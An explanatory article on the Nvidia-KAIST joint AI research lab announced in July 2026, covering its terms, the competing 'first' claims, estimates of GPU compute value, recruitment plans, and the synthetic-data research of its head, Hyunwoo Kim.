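# The Nvidia-KAIST joint AI research lab in Seoul

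## What Nvidia and KAIST agreed in July 2026

The Nvidia-KAIST Joint AI Research Lab is a collaboration between Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the processors used for modern AI, and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a public research university in South Korea. They announced it on July 23, 2026. The lab belongs to KAIST's Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI in Seoul and will develop AI models and agents for the Korean language and Korean industry. Nvidia values the collaboration at $300 million over an initial five years, and most of that sum will come as computing time.

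### The parties and the basic concepts

KAIST was founded in 1971 and has its main campus in Daejeon, in central South Korea. Its AI school is named after Kim Jae-chul, honorary chairman of the Dongwon Group, a Korean food and fishing business. According to Hwang's *Chairman Kim Jae-cheol's 'AI Voyage'.. 50 Billion Won Donation to KAIST*, Kim pledged 50 billion won over ten years in 2020, and KAIST planned to rename the school after him and double its faculty. Digital Today reported that a further pledge in January 2026 brought his total to 60.3 billion won, or about $43 million at 1,400 won to the dollar. One year of the computing that Nvidia expects to contribute would be worth more than that total.

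An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model processes many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later outputs. Training a large model can take weeks on thousands of GPUs, the processors, sold mainly by Nvidia, on which most AI models train and run. "Computing" here means time on these processors, whether to train a model or to run it. English-language announcements usually call it "compute".

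A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses. An open model is one whose trained parameters people can download and adapt under a published licence. Nemotron, the name that appears most often in the joint lab's plans, is Nvidia's family of open models, with accompanying datasets and training methods. A university can train a Nemotron model further on Korean text, which costs far less than building a model from scratch.

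Nvidia and KAIST named agentic AI, the field that builds AI agents, as the joint lab's subject. An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. A chatbot asked about a late parcel writes a reply, whereas an agent would look up the order, query the carrier's system, find that the address was wrong, correct it and check that the correction went through.

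### The terms

Nvidia (2026) set out the terms in a press release. Neither party appears to have published the agreement itself, so the exact wording of the release matters.

| Subject | What Nvidia announced | What Nvidia left open |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | A "$300 million collaboration" | How much each party contributes |
| Duration | "An initial five-year period" | The starting date and the conditions for renewal |
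| Computing | The total is "expected to include" $50 million a year, through Nvidia's cloud partners in Korea | The number and type of GPUs, and the price at which Nvidia values them |
| Researchers | The lab "plans to fund" at least 10 KAIST researchers annually | The amount for each, and who chooses them |
| Internships | "Internship opportunities at NVIDIA" for each funded researcher | Length and place |
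| Full-time jobs | Nvidia "plans to hire exceptional Korean researchers" | How many, where and when |
| Models | Models for Korean and for Korean uses, built with Nemotron, "among the lab's priorities" | How many models, by when and under what licence |

The release states some of the practical arrangements in the plain future tense. The lab "will be established" at the school in Seoul; Hyunwoo Kim, then still at Nvidia, "will serve as head" once KAIST employs him; and computing from Nvidia's Korean cloud partners "will provide researchers with direct access" to Nvidia's latest infrastructure. The release is less consistent about money and jobs. Its opening summary lists computing, funding for at least 10 researchers a year and full-time jobs as part of what the collaboration "includes". The body, which spells out the terms, describes the funding and hiring as planned and the $50 million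 a year in computing, by far the largest item, as expected. The $300 million figure looks firm because it is used to describe the collaboration, but the same sentence uses "expected" for the breakdown.

The breakdown is also incomplete. Five years at $50 million comes to $250 million, which leaves $50 million, or $10 million a year, that Nvidia has not itemised. Funding for researchers must come out of this remainder. Split among the minimum of ten researchers, it would give each $1 million a year, far more than any graduate stipend, so it presumably also covers other things, perhaps the internships or the salaries of Nvidia's own staff. The release's subtitle also mentions "joint appointments", meaning posts held at both institutions at once, but the text below it does not explain who would hold them.

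KAIST's Korean announcement, dated July 24 local time, gives the same terms in firmer language. 김 (2026), in *KAIST·엔비디아, 'AI 공동연구소' 설립한다*, a report for the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, says without "expected" or "plans to" that computing will be provided every year and that the lab will support at least ten researchers. It describes only the full-time hiring as a plan. The Korean account adds that Hyunwoo Kim sets the research direction and oversees joint work between KAIST's researchers and Nvidia's research organisation abroad.

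American securities law probably explains part of the gap between the two versions. Companies listed in the United States routinely label statements about the future as "forward-looking" to limit their liability if those statements prove wrong, and Nvidia's release ends with a long disclaimer that covers its expectations for the collaboration with KAIST. The disclaimer is standard and doesn't indicate doubt about this project. Still, Nvidia will presumably provide most of the value, so its own hedged wording is the safer guide to what it has committed to do.

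### From June to November

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, landed in Seoul on June 5, 2026 for several days of meetings. *Nvidia broadens ties with Korean firms during CEO's Seoul swing* (Nam, 2026), dated June 8, describes a wide expansion of Nvidia's partnerships with Korean businesses, including joint chip development. Nvidia's own log of the trip, *Seoul Purpose*, covers meetings with LG, SK, Hyundai, Naver and Doosan, as well as a baseball game and barbecue meals. Huang also visited Seoul National University, where students were building agents. KAIST does not come up, and if it was already negotiating with Nvidia in June, neither made it public.

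The announcement came seven weeks later in San Francisco, where South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, had travelled for an AI summit with Korean business leaders and the heads of several American AI companies. Nvidia announced the joint lab on July 23 (July 24 in Korea), and Lee and Huang met and appeared on stage together on July 24. The lab was small compared with other plans reported on Nvidia's running blog about the summit. SK Group and Nvidia announced plans for a partnership of more than $500 billion in AI infrastructure, and the lab's $300 million is less than a tenth of one percent of that amount. Naver, Korea's largest internet company, said with its partners that it would expand one data centre to roughly 100,000 GPUs.

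The sum is still very large for a university department, and the setting helps explain how it was described. Lee was presenting Korea as a future centre of the AI industry, and a research lab let Nvidia offer something to Korean science as well as to Korean buyers of its chips.

KAIST expected Hyunwoo Kim to take up his post in August. He had done so by November 10, according to *Nvidia, KAIST tackle Korean AI's data shortage* (Jie, 2026), a Korea Herald report that describes him as an assistant professor at KAIST and head of the joint lab. That day he told reporters in Seoul the lab's first concrete research goal, a public set of at least one million Korean training samples in 2027. Nvidia had emphasized agents and models for Korean in July, but in November Kim said that good training data was scarcer and that the lab would not build another foundation model. The lab still plans to work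 on agents, after the data. As of early December 2026, the briefing appears to be the latest public news of the lab.

### What "launch" meant

Little of the lab existed on July 23, although the headline of Nvidia's press release described the two parties as launching it. The designated head did not work at KAIST, and the text of the release described the lab's establishment as a future event. KAIST (2026) wrote in the headline of its July 27 newsletter that the two institutions were establishing a lab, but in the sentence below that they were about to establish one. In November, Jie wrote that they had "announced plans" in July.

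Neither party mentioned a signing in July or an opening ceremony. Some signed document probably exists, since institutions rarely put a figure of $300 million in a joint announcement without one, and lawyers on both sides will have seen the text. But KAIST usually publicises signings with a photograph of the two signatories, and it announced this deal without one. Most likely, the parties had agreed on the outline and left much of the detail for later.

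Events in the following months fit that reading. EconoTimes' *Nvidia-KAIST Lab Sets 2027 Goal for Korean AI Training Data* (2026), a summary of the Korea Herald's reporting, noted that Nvidia had begun recruiting full-time researchers in Korea and expected the first hires by the end of the year, but that the lab had yet to settle its industry partners or the intellectual property terms that decide who owns the results. In November the lab had a head, a location and a first project. Nvidia and KAIST have not made public whether the lab's researchers had used any of the $50 million in computing for the first year, or when that year began.

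### Seoul or Pangyo

For now, the lab's location is the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI in Seoul, which Nvidia named in the announcement and where Jie still placed the lab in November. The confusion arises because the school is getting a new building in Pangyo, a technology district in Seongnam, just south of the capital. According to Asia Economy's *Seongnam City Breaks Ground on KAIST Kim Jaecheol Graduate School of AI*, the groundbreaking took place on February 26, five months before the announcement.

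Edaily's *안철수 “판교 카이스트 AI대학원, 엔비디아와 함께 세계로”* (2026) reported a July 24 Facebook post by Ahn Cheol-soo, a lawmaker of the conservative People Power Party. Ahn wrote that the KAIST AI school in Pangyo, a project he had promoted, was going out into the world with Huang's Nvidia. He valued the deal at 420 billion won, which is the same $300 million. Ahn was claiming some credit for a local project and is not a party to the agreement, so his post is not evidence that the lab will open in Pangyo.

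He may later prove partly right. The agreement runs for at least five years, and the AI school will presumably move people into its new building. If it moves some of its research to Pangyo in that time, the joint lab could move too. Neither Nvidia nor KAIST has announced such a move.

### Two other Nvidia centres from the same week

News of two more Nvidia projects at Korean universities came within three days of the announcement, and these are easy to confuse with the joint lab. Both are called NVIDIA AI Technology Center, a name Nvidia uses in many countries for research partnerships with universities, public institutes and companies.

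One is at Seoul National University, in the same city as the joint lab. *엔비디아, 서울대와 AI 기술센터 설립…피지컬 AI 인재 키운다* (송, 2026) reported on July 25 that the two sides would set it up together. It will cover foundation models, AI for science, methods for running heavy calculations on GPUs, and physical AI, which controls robots, vehicles and other machines. The university's researchers are to use Nemotron, as well as Cosmos, Nvidia's open models for predicting how physical scenes unfold. The partners will look into cooperating on computing infrastructure, but no amount is stated.

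The other is also at KAIST, where the Department of Mechanical Engineering, a separate unit from the AI school, is setting up a centre for what it calls human physical AI. Its first goal, according to *KAIST-엔비디아, 피지컬 AI 테크놀로지센터 설립* (정, 2026), is a foundation model of human motion. The department has collected large amounts of movement data from people wearing robotic supports. A model trained on such data could help a wearable robot or a humanoid anticipate what a person is about to do. A steering committee will review progress every six months, and Nvidia's specialists will teach a first group of five to ten students.

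This centre differs most clearly from the joint lab in its funding. Jeong Jin-yong, a visiting professor in the department, told 박 (2026), in *KAIST-엔비디아, "인체동작 파운데이션 모델 개발"*, that neither side gives the other any money and each pays for its own research. He expected Nvidia's team to number five or six. He also said that the parties had already concluded their agreement online and would hold the ceremony later in the year. No one has publicly given that much detail about the agreement for the $300 million lab. Nvidia wrote on its blog that it was "planning" both Technology Centers, while KAIST reported in its newsletter that the mechanical engineers' centre was launching.

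### The claims to be first

Nvidia and KAIST both presented the joint lab as a first, but in different words. Nvidia called it "the first joint AI lab between a Korean university and any global technology company" on its blog. KAIST called it Asia's first joint AI research lab, without qualification, in a newsletter headline. Jie described it most carefully, as Asia's first joint AI research lab between Nvidia and a university.

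An earlier agreement at KAIST casts doubt on Nvidia's claim. On April 30, 2024, the university announced that it had signed a memorandum to create the NAVER-Intel-KAIST AI Joint Research Center on its Daejeon campus. Intel is a global technology company, and KAIST (2024) wrote that Intel was supporting a joint research centre at a Korean university for the first time. The centre was to run for three years initially, with about 20 professors and 100 graduate students. Research was due to start that July, with 20 to 30 projects planned for the first two years. The work was to focus on open-source software for Gaudi, Intel's rival to Nvidia's GPUs. Asia Economy's *Naver, Intel, and KAIST AI Joint Research Center Establishment MOU* presented the project as a counterattack on CUDA, the programming software that ties developers to Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia had some reason to know about it.

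The claim as worded is wrong, because the 2024 centre counts by the standard that Nvidia applied to its own project. The claim could still be defended in a few ways. Intel was arguably the junior of the centre's three partners, since the two co-directors and the officials whom KAIST listed at the signing came from KAIST and Naver's cloud company. A "lab" with one foreign company as sole partner could also be considered different from a "center" with two companies behind it. Finally, KAIST's account dates from the signing, so it is evidence of an agreement and not of the planned research, but the joint lab was also an agreement in July 2026.

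An even earlier partnership makes the Nvidia lab somewhat less novel. In 2021 KAIST's AI school and Naver agreed to create a joint research centre for very large AI models, as Asia Economy reported in *Naver and KAIST Establish AI Joint Research Center*. Naver is Korean, so this does not contradict Nvidia, which evidently had foreign companies in mind. The school's dean was already Jung Song, who in 2026 called the Nvidia lab a new model of cooperation between universities and industry.

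KAIST's headline is wrong for the same reason as Nvidia's claim, since the 2024 centre was also a joint AI research centre in Asia. The headline is more likely to be true if it is read as shorthand for Jie's version, but that depends on how one classifies the Technology Centers. According to Park's list in ZDNet Korea, they operate in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and have operated in Korea since 2021 with KISTI, which is a government institute for scientific computing and not a university. The list does not identify the partners in the other three places. If a university hosts any of those centres, Nvidia already had a joint AI research venture with an Asian university before 2026.

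Whether that would make it a joint lab depends partly on how the term is defined. The mechanical engineers' centre at KAIST suggests that a Technology Center can be a light arrangement, with a committee, some expert advice and no transfer of funds, whereas the joint lab has its own head and a stated budget. That distinction makes "Asia's first between Nvidia and a university" defensible, though this is a much narrower claim than the one Nvidia made.

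## Turning $50 million a year into usable computing

Nvidia expects to contribute $50 million a year in computing. The contribution is in kind, so researchers will get time on GPUs and KAIST will probably never handle the money. How many hours they get depends on the price Nvidia assigns to each hour, which Nvidia (2026) does not disclose. The same $50 million would likely cover fewer hours at the market price than at Nvidia's own cost.

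### What an hour costs

A GPU that runs all year works 8,760 hours, so the number of GPUs the lab could keep running day and night is:

GPUs = $50,000,000 ÷ (8,760 × price per GPU-hour)

Prices are easiest to find for the H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that is still widely used. In mid-October, an index of actual rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The largest cloud companies ask far more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) puts Google's July list price at about $11.06 and the full range at $1.38 to $12.29 for practically the same chip.

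Nvidia promised the lab its "latest" infrastructure, which should mean chips newer than the H100. The B200, from the next generation, rented for $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier, according to figures from the index firm Ornn in 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

None of these prices is specific to Korea. There appears to be no public index of Korean rental prices, but a government purchase allows a rough estimate. *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (한, 2026) reports that the science ministry's programme agreed in June 2026 to pay Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group 2.08 trillion won for 9,704 GPUs. Most of them are B300s, an improved version of the B200. The average price is about $153,000 per GPU at 1,400 won to the dollar, or $3.49 an hour over five years of continuous use. The programme's name, given in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈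 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026), covers operating support as well as purchase and installation, but it is unclear how many years of electricity and staff the sum includes. A commercial rental price would normally be higher.

### From hours to trained models

The number of GPUs still says little about what the lab could train. A common rule of thumb gives the arithmetic that a training run needs:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

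Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

Nemotron-4 340B, a model Nvidia released in 2024, has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens. The rule gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 18 trillion trillion. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision for such training, and a B200 about 2,250 trillion. Real training runs fall well short of these speeds because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Nvidia's technical report on the model lists about 41 percent of peak speed on 6,144 H100s.

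The table below assumes 40 percent. It treats the government's newer GPUs as if they were B200s, which probably understates their speed.

| Basis for the price | Price per GPU-hour | GPUs running all year | Time to repeat the Nemotron-4 340B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, actual rentals, October | $2.74 | 2,080 | 8.5 months |
| H100, median advertised price, October | $3.53 | 1,620 | 11 months |
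| H100, Google's list price, July | $11.06 | 520 | 34 months |
| B200, rental index, early December | $8.92 | 640 | 12 months |
| Korean government purchase, spread over five years | $3.49 | 1,630 | 5 months |

At ordinary market prices, a year of the lab's computing would cover about one training run of a large 2024 model, with little or nothing left for the tests and failed attempts that come before it. Newer designs need much less computing. Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, and only those count toward the compute estimate. Training it on 25 trillion tokens would take the lab's 640 B200s about ten days.

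The $50 million rents fewer GPUs when prices rise. At the September price, it would have kept almost 900 B200s running instead of 640. Prices for longer contracts have risen more slowly. Between May and November, the price of renting a B200 rose 28 percent at short notice, 22 percent on a 12-month contract and 14 percent on a 24-month contract, according to Silicon Data's figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

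Future GPU rents are hard to predict. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November. A few days later, the summary by 中财网 attributed a small dip in on-demand prices to a one-off regulatory change and found the wider market steady. It matters more to the lab whether the agreement fixes a sum in dollars or a number of GPUs, which is also unknown. If it fixes a dollar sum to be spent at market rates, KAIST's researchers will get fewer GPU hours when rents rise and more when they fall. If it fixes the number of GPUs, Nvidia or its partners would carry that risk.

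### Access through Korean cloud companies

An Nvidia Cloud Partner is a company that rents out access to Nvidia GPUs in its own data centres under a partnership with Nvidia. A researcher at KAIST would log in over the network, copy in the data and the training program, and request a number of GPUs. Scheduling software starts the job once enough of them are free. The program saves its progress at intervals so that a broken machine doesn't ruin weeks of work. The partner meters the hours and charges them to an account. Nvidia presumably pays the lab's account or supplies credits for it, but neither side has explained the mechanism.

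Neither Nvidia nor KAIST has named a partner for the lab. In an earlier release about Korean infrastructure, Nvidia (2025) listed Naver Cloud and SK Telecom as Nvidia Cloud Partners. It described NHN Cloud and Kakao as suppliers to the government but did not call them Cloud Partners. Naver would be an obvious choice. It already had ties to KAIST's AI school, and Nvidia said in June that Naver was the first Korean company to join the Nemotron Coalition, a group that contributes to Nvidia's open models. SK Telecom plans a much larger AI cloud of its own.

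Finding space for the lab's 640 B200s should not be difficult. NHN Cloud has 7,656 in a single data centre in western Seoul (한, 2026, *엔비디아 칩 7656장 열기, 물로 식힌다…NHN클라우드 'AI 심장' 가보니*), about twelve times as many.

The partner's finances matter too, because the agreement runs for five years and the rental business is young. 이 (2026), in *韓, 외부 자본 손잡고 부담 분산… 수익성 확보는 숙제*, distinguishes Korean providers from American start-ups that do little except rent out GPUs. The Korean companies already had established cloud, platform and IT services businesses, so many observers see their risk as different, but they too have yet to recover very large investments. A partner in financial difficulty would be more likely to raise prices or delay new equipment than to shut down, and the lab could presumably move to another one.

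### Korea's 260,000 GPUs

All the lab's figures are small compared with the plan that Nvidia and the Korean government announced on October 31, 2025, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju. Korea was to add more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs: about 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and 60,000 for Naver Cloud. Even the 2,080 H100s in the first row of the table would be less than one percent of that total.

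Most of the 260,000 GPUs have not arrived. Choi Hyung-du, an opposition lawmaker, obtained figures from the science ministry and its IT promotion agency, NIPA, for a parliamentary audit in October 2026. According to 한's report on the figures, the companies' share of 210,000 GPUs is the sum of their own announcements, which are not backed by any agreement with the government or commitment to it. SK Telecom plans to start service in stages from 2029, Samsung will install its GPUs over several years, and Hyundai has yet to work out the details. The ministry gave no year-by-year figures for the companies, saying these were undecided or trade secrets, so there is no reliable national total.

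The government itself had 13,100 GPUs in service in October, or 5 percent of the national plan. Another 8,500 for a supercomputer and about 2,600 from the 2026 purchase were being set up, while some 7,100 had not been delivered. The ministry had been describing about 35,000 as "secured", a figure that included orders and counted undelivered chips at their B200 equivalent.

On November 13 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that about 21,000 B200 equivalents were in hand, 14,000 more would arrive by early 2027, and a further 15,000 would come through a planned national computing centre. He was responding to worries about supply after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the day before and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over on an interim basis. Nvidia told Korean officials at a meeting that it would carry out the 260,000-GPU plan as announced, according to 안 (2026),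 in *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*. The projects that 안 lists from that meeting include joint research on physical AI, but not the KAIST lab. Hyunwoo Kim's briefing on the lab took place two days before the resignation. Nothing suggests that Huang's resignation affected the lab's terms, but no public statement rules it out.

The lab needs several hundred GPUs, and Korean providers already operate many times that number, so delays to the national plan would have a limited effect on the lab. They would hurt mainly by keeping competition for existing machines high or by postponing access to newer ones.

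### Dividing up the hours

The lab can reserve machines for months or years, rent them on demand by the hour, or combine the two. Reserved machines are available whenever researchers need them, but they cost money even when idle at night and during holidays. On-demand machines cost nothing when the lab isn't using them, but they may be unavailable during a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described one such shortage in the spring of 2026, when available clusters were very hard to find.

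Long reservations normally come with a discount, but that spring they sometimes cost extra because some companies would pay above the current rate to be sure of having GPUs later (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Over five years, a reservation at a sensible price still looks like the better deal. Renting one B200 for that long at the December rate would cost about $390,000, two and a half times what the Korean government agreed to pay for each of its mostly newer GPUs. The lab will do best if it reserves enough machines for its steady work and rents more for the occasional large job.

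The size of those jobs depends on the research. A single big training run needs hundreds or thousands of GPUs at once, with very fast connections between them, while small experiments can run separately on whatever GPUs are free. Small experiments should dominate at first, since no new foundation model is planned and the lab will, according to Jie, work on training data and how existing models learn from it.

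A typical experiment would train the same small model on two versions of a dataset and compare the results. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would take about 560 hours on one B200, or nine hours on 64 of them, and cost $5,000 at the December price. The annual budget would cover about 10,000 such runs.

Writing the million Korean samples that the lab promised for 2027 would need even less. Suppose each sample is 2,000 tokens long and the model writing it uses 100 billion parameters per token. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, since no training is involved. Even at a tenth of peak speed, a million samples would cost about $4,400. If the lab kept only one draft in 100, the bill would reach $440,000, which is less than one percent of a year's computing. Checking the drafts with other models would raise the bill, perhaps several times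 over. Even so, the first project can't use up $50 million a year, and the lab will need much more ambitious work, probably on agents, to use what Nvidia has offered.

Receiving computing time instead of cash also limits how the lab can save money. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that GPU rents have risen in 2026 while the price of finished output from AI companies, which charge by the token, has plunged. With cash, the lab could buy tokens where that was cheaper and spend the savings on people. It can't do that with hours on Nvidia's partners' machines unless the agreement allows exchanges that the parties haven't mentioned.

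Neither party has said who will divide up the hours. Kim sets the lab's research direction, so he presumably has the most say, but Nvidia might want a vote, and other groups at KAIST may ask for a share. An equal division would give each of ten funded researchers 64 B200s, but GPUs would sit idle whenever a researcher was writing a paper. Most large research clusters avoid this by pooling their GPUs, running urgent jobs first and filling the gaps with long, low-priority ones.

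The joint lab would have a generous amount of computing by Korean academic standards, whatever the method. 최 (2026) reported in *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원⋯NIPA "내년 정식 사업 추진"* that NIPA offered universities, research institutes and smaller companies a free trial this autumn, with between 8 and 32 B300s per project for 43 days. The largest grant comes to 33,000 GPU-hours. At the December B200 price, the joint lab would have 170 times as many GPU-hours every year.

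### How the computing could fall short

GPU time can easily go to waste, as it did in the government's program. Of the 13,100 GPUs in service, the ministry distributed about 10,000 to universities, companies and national projects starting in February 2026. Average use was 26.8 percent in March and did not reach 51.5 percent until September, according to 한's report. The ministry reassigned 2,232 GPUs that the teams building Korea's national AI models had left unused before August. Getting from contract to distribution took about six months, and use took about five more to reach half.

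The ministry replied that even skilled users reach only 50 to 60 percent, which is a fair point because researchers need time to prepare data and study results. But if the lab used its machines as little as those users did in March, $50 million in computing would yield about $13 million of work. This loss is on top of the gap between peak and actual speed in the table. The lab should avoid part of the delay because its partners can assign it machines that are already running. But it had only just begun hiring in the autumn, and ten researchers will struggle to keep 640 GPUs busy in their first months.

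The lab can have both long queues and idle machines in the same year. Researchers all want the machines before a conference deadline, but half of them may be idle a month later. An annual average would not show this, so the lab would need to publish waiting times as well as hours used.

It would be harder to notice if Nvidia supplied older chips. Nvidia promised the "latest" infrastructure without naming a model, and the B200 is no longer the newest. 钛媒体 noted that B200 rents have risen much faster than those of the older H100 and A100, so a partner has good reason to keep its best machines for customers who pay full price. For small experiments, an H100 at $2.74 may be better value than a B200 at $8.92, since the B200 is only a little over twice as fast in this kind of training. But a large agent or a very long document needs the newer chip's bigger memory. Research papers usually list the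 hardware used, so the lab's first publications should show which chips it received.

The stated value may be the least reliable figure. If Nvidia counted each H100 hour at Google's list price of $11.06 but paid a partner $2.74, its $50 million contribution would cost it about $12 million, and researchers would get a quarter of the hours that $50 million would buy at the lower rate. There is no evidence that Nvidia does this, but a company that contributes computing can choose how to price it, and outsiders have had little to compare that price with. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* pointed out that two companies may unknowingly pay very different rates for identical capacity. The American exchange CME has planned futures contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices, subject to regulatory review, which would create a public reference price. Outsiders cannot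 check the $50 million until the lab reports GPU-hours by type of chip.

### Money that returns to Nvidia

Some critics of the AI boom object to Nvidia's financial support for its own customers. Nvidia lends to them, invests in them or gives guarantees for them, then records sales when they buy its chips. This makes demand look stronger than it would be if the customers had to find the money elsewhere, and the arrangement could collapse if they can't earn enough from the chips. 中财网 reports that Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for cloud customers, though it would have to pay only if a customer failed to.

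The KAIST lab is a smaller version of the same arrangement. If Nvidia pays a Korean partner for the lab's computing, the partner has more revenue to spend on Nvidia GPUs. Part of the $50 million a year would return to Nvidia as high-margin sales, so the gift would cost Nvidia less than its stated value.

This carries little weight here as an argument about Nvidia's accounts. All five years of the lab's computing amount to about 0.2 percent of those guarantees, and part of what a partner receives goes to electricity, buildings and staff. Korean cloud companies also have many other customers, including their own government, and would be unlikely to order GPUs because of one university lab.

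The researchers get the same computing hours whether or not the money returns to Nvidia. Companies have long given universities their own products, and a gift that costs the giver less than its market value can still be worth that value to the recipient. The criticism applies better to the headline figure, because readers may compare it with cash donations such as Kim Jae-chul's 60.3 billion won. KAIST can spend his money on salaries, buildings or another manufacturer's processors, whereas the computing will run on Nvidia's processors.

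## Recruiting researchers and keeping them in Korea

The lab also needs people who can use the computing. Nvidia and KAIST plan to fund researchers at KAIST, offer them internships at Nvidia and open full-time Nvidia jobs to Korean researchers. In July, Nvidia quoted Hyunwoo Kim as hoping the plan would help Korea "attract and retain top AI scientists". It could also help Nvidia recruit them, which would conflict with keeping them in Korea if the jobs are in California.

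### Places, internships and jobs

Neither Nvidia nor KAIST has said whether the 10 or more KAIST researchers funded each year will be students, postdoctoral researchers or professors, or whether they will be new people each year. The minimum over five years could be 10 people if the same researchers keep their places, or 50 if new ones are chosen every year.

In a recent job advertisement, KAIST's MLV Lab, a machine-vision group, offered postdoctoral researchers 90 million won a year, including the institution's own contributions, and another 50 million won for research. That comes to about $100,000 a person. Ten such places would cost $1 million a year, a tenth of what remains of the $300 million after computing. The joint lab could afford many more than ten people, unless most of the remainder is for something else.

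Each funded researcher is to have the chance to intern at Nvidia. KAIST students could already do this. Yujeong Chae, a doctoral student, joined Nvidia Korea as an engineering intern in 2025, according to KAIST's *NVIDIA Korea Internship Participation News (March, 2025)*, and NVIDIA's *Kinam Kim* profiles another KAIST doctoral student, now a research intern at the company. The joint lab would make the opportunity part of the funding, so students would no longer have to find it themselves. Students who intern in Seoul can keep seeing their KAIST supervisors, but spending months in California introduces them to people who might offer them a permanent job there.

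The full-time jobs are the part of the plan with the least public information. In July, Nvidia did not say how many there would be or where. 김's account of KAIST's announcement adds only that they will be regular research posts. Nvidia was recruiting in South Korea by November, according to EconoTimes, which suggests the jobs will be there, though it could also be recruiting for an office elsewhere. Nvidia expected the first hires by the end of the year, but as of early December neither Nvidia nor KAIST appears to have announced any.

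Nvidia is filling other jobs in Seoul, so new Nvidia staff there are not evidence that the lab's hiring has begun. In June the company advertised for a physical AI solution architect, an engineer who helps customers design systems, at a planned technology centre in Korea, according to Herald Business' *Nvidia posts job listing for physical AI solution architect based in Seoul*. Jensen Huang said Nvidia would find a site once it had enough staff, and that he thought it would be in Seoul, Digital Today reported. The Korea Herald later found more openings on Nvidia's careers website, including one dated June 30 for a simulation engineer in industrial physics and robotics. All of these openings came before the joint lab was announced and concern engineering for Korean industry.

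### The head of the lab

Hyunwoo Kim studied psychology and computer science at Yonsei University and earned his doctorate at Seoul National University. He then worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and as a postdoctoral researcher at Nvidia under Yejin Choi, a prominent language researcher, according to the Computation & Cognition Lab's *Hyunwoo Kim*. That lab is his research group at KAIST and is separate from the joint lab. Its research topics include training data and how models reason about people.

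Kim's return is a small example of what the programme is meant to achieve, but the programme did not cause it. In January 2025, a year and a half before Nvidia and KAIST made the joint lab public, he announced that he would join KAIST in 2026. His move may have helped bring the lab about.

KAIST has another Hyunwoo Kim, an associate professor in the School of Computing who is also affiliated with the AI school (MLV Lab, *Hyunwoo J Kim*). He runs the machine-vision group that placed the job advertisement and has no announced role in the joint lab.

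### Three of his papers

Kim's best-known paper, *SODA* (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2022), is also the one closest to the lab's plan for a million Korean training samples. The researchers wanted a large collection of everyday conversations in English. People seldom record such conversations, and privacy rules restrict the use of text messages, so they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, write the conversations.

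They started with a database of common-sense facts about social life. One entry links moving closer to a goal with the need to take a first step. A template turned the entry into plain sentences about a woman called Madeleine. GPT-3.5 expanded those sentences into a very short story in which her coach encourages her, and then wrote their conversation.

The researchers generated 2.2 million conversations and kept 1,486,896. They discarded 11.3 percent for having more than two speakers, 6.3 percent for faults such as repetition, and 5.6 percent because a speaker wasn't human. Other filters removed dangerous or toxic content and conversations that left out the event they were supposed to be about. Each conversation cost about two cents.

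Paid raters then compared 300 of these conversations with 300 from each of two collections written by people. They preferred the synthetic ones on almost every criterion, including natural flow. This is limited evidence, because the human collections were also artificial rather than recordings of real talk. A test without the database was more useful for the joint lab. When the researchers simply asked GPT-3.5 for a long conversation, raters found the results less specific and less interesting, but their flow was not significantly different. The model could already write fluently, so the starting facts mainly improved the content.

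The joint lab plans similar work in Korean, generating realistic documents from limited information. It can't just translate the old material, because Kim and colleagues took their characters' names from American social security records, and many of the situations are presumably American too. Korean verb endings also change with the relationship between speaker and listener, so a Korean version would need starting facts that establish who is talking to whom. It would also need Korean raters to judge the result.

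In *SODA* the researchers threw away bad samples. A later method repairs good ones. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Retro-Search*, with Kim as one of five joint first authors, worked on reasoning traces, the long text that a model writes while it works through a problem. Models often drop a promising idea too early and try another. The method takes a trace that ended in the right answer, goes back to a point where the model changed course, and has a model continue the earlier idea instead. If that reaches the right answer in fewer steps, the new path replaces the old one, and the search moves on to the next thought. The scoring rule is simple:

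value of a path = γⁿ if its answer is correct, and 0 if not

Here n is the number of steps still needed and γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.9, a correct path of 10 steps scores 0.35 and one of 20 steps scores 0.12. After training on its own shortened traces, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 31 percent less on seven sets of math problems and did 7.7 percent better.

The researchers also used a smaller, cheaper model to revise the traces of a larger one, which is useful to a lab that wants to improve a large amount of data. But the method needs problems with a known right answer, such as those in mathematics, and most Korean documents don't contain them.

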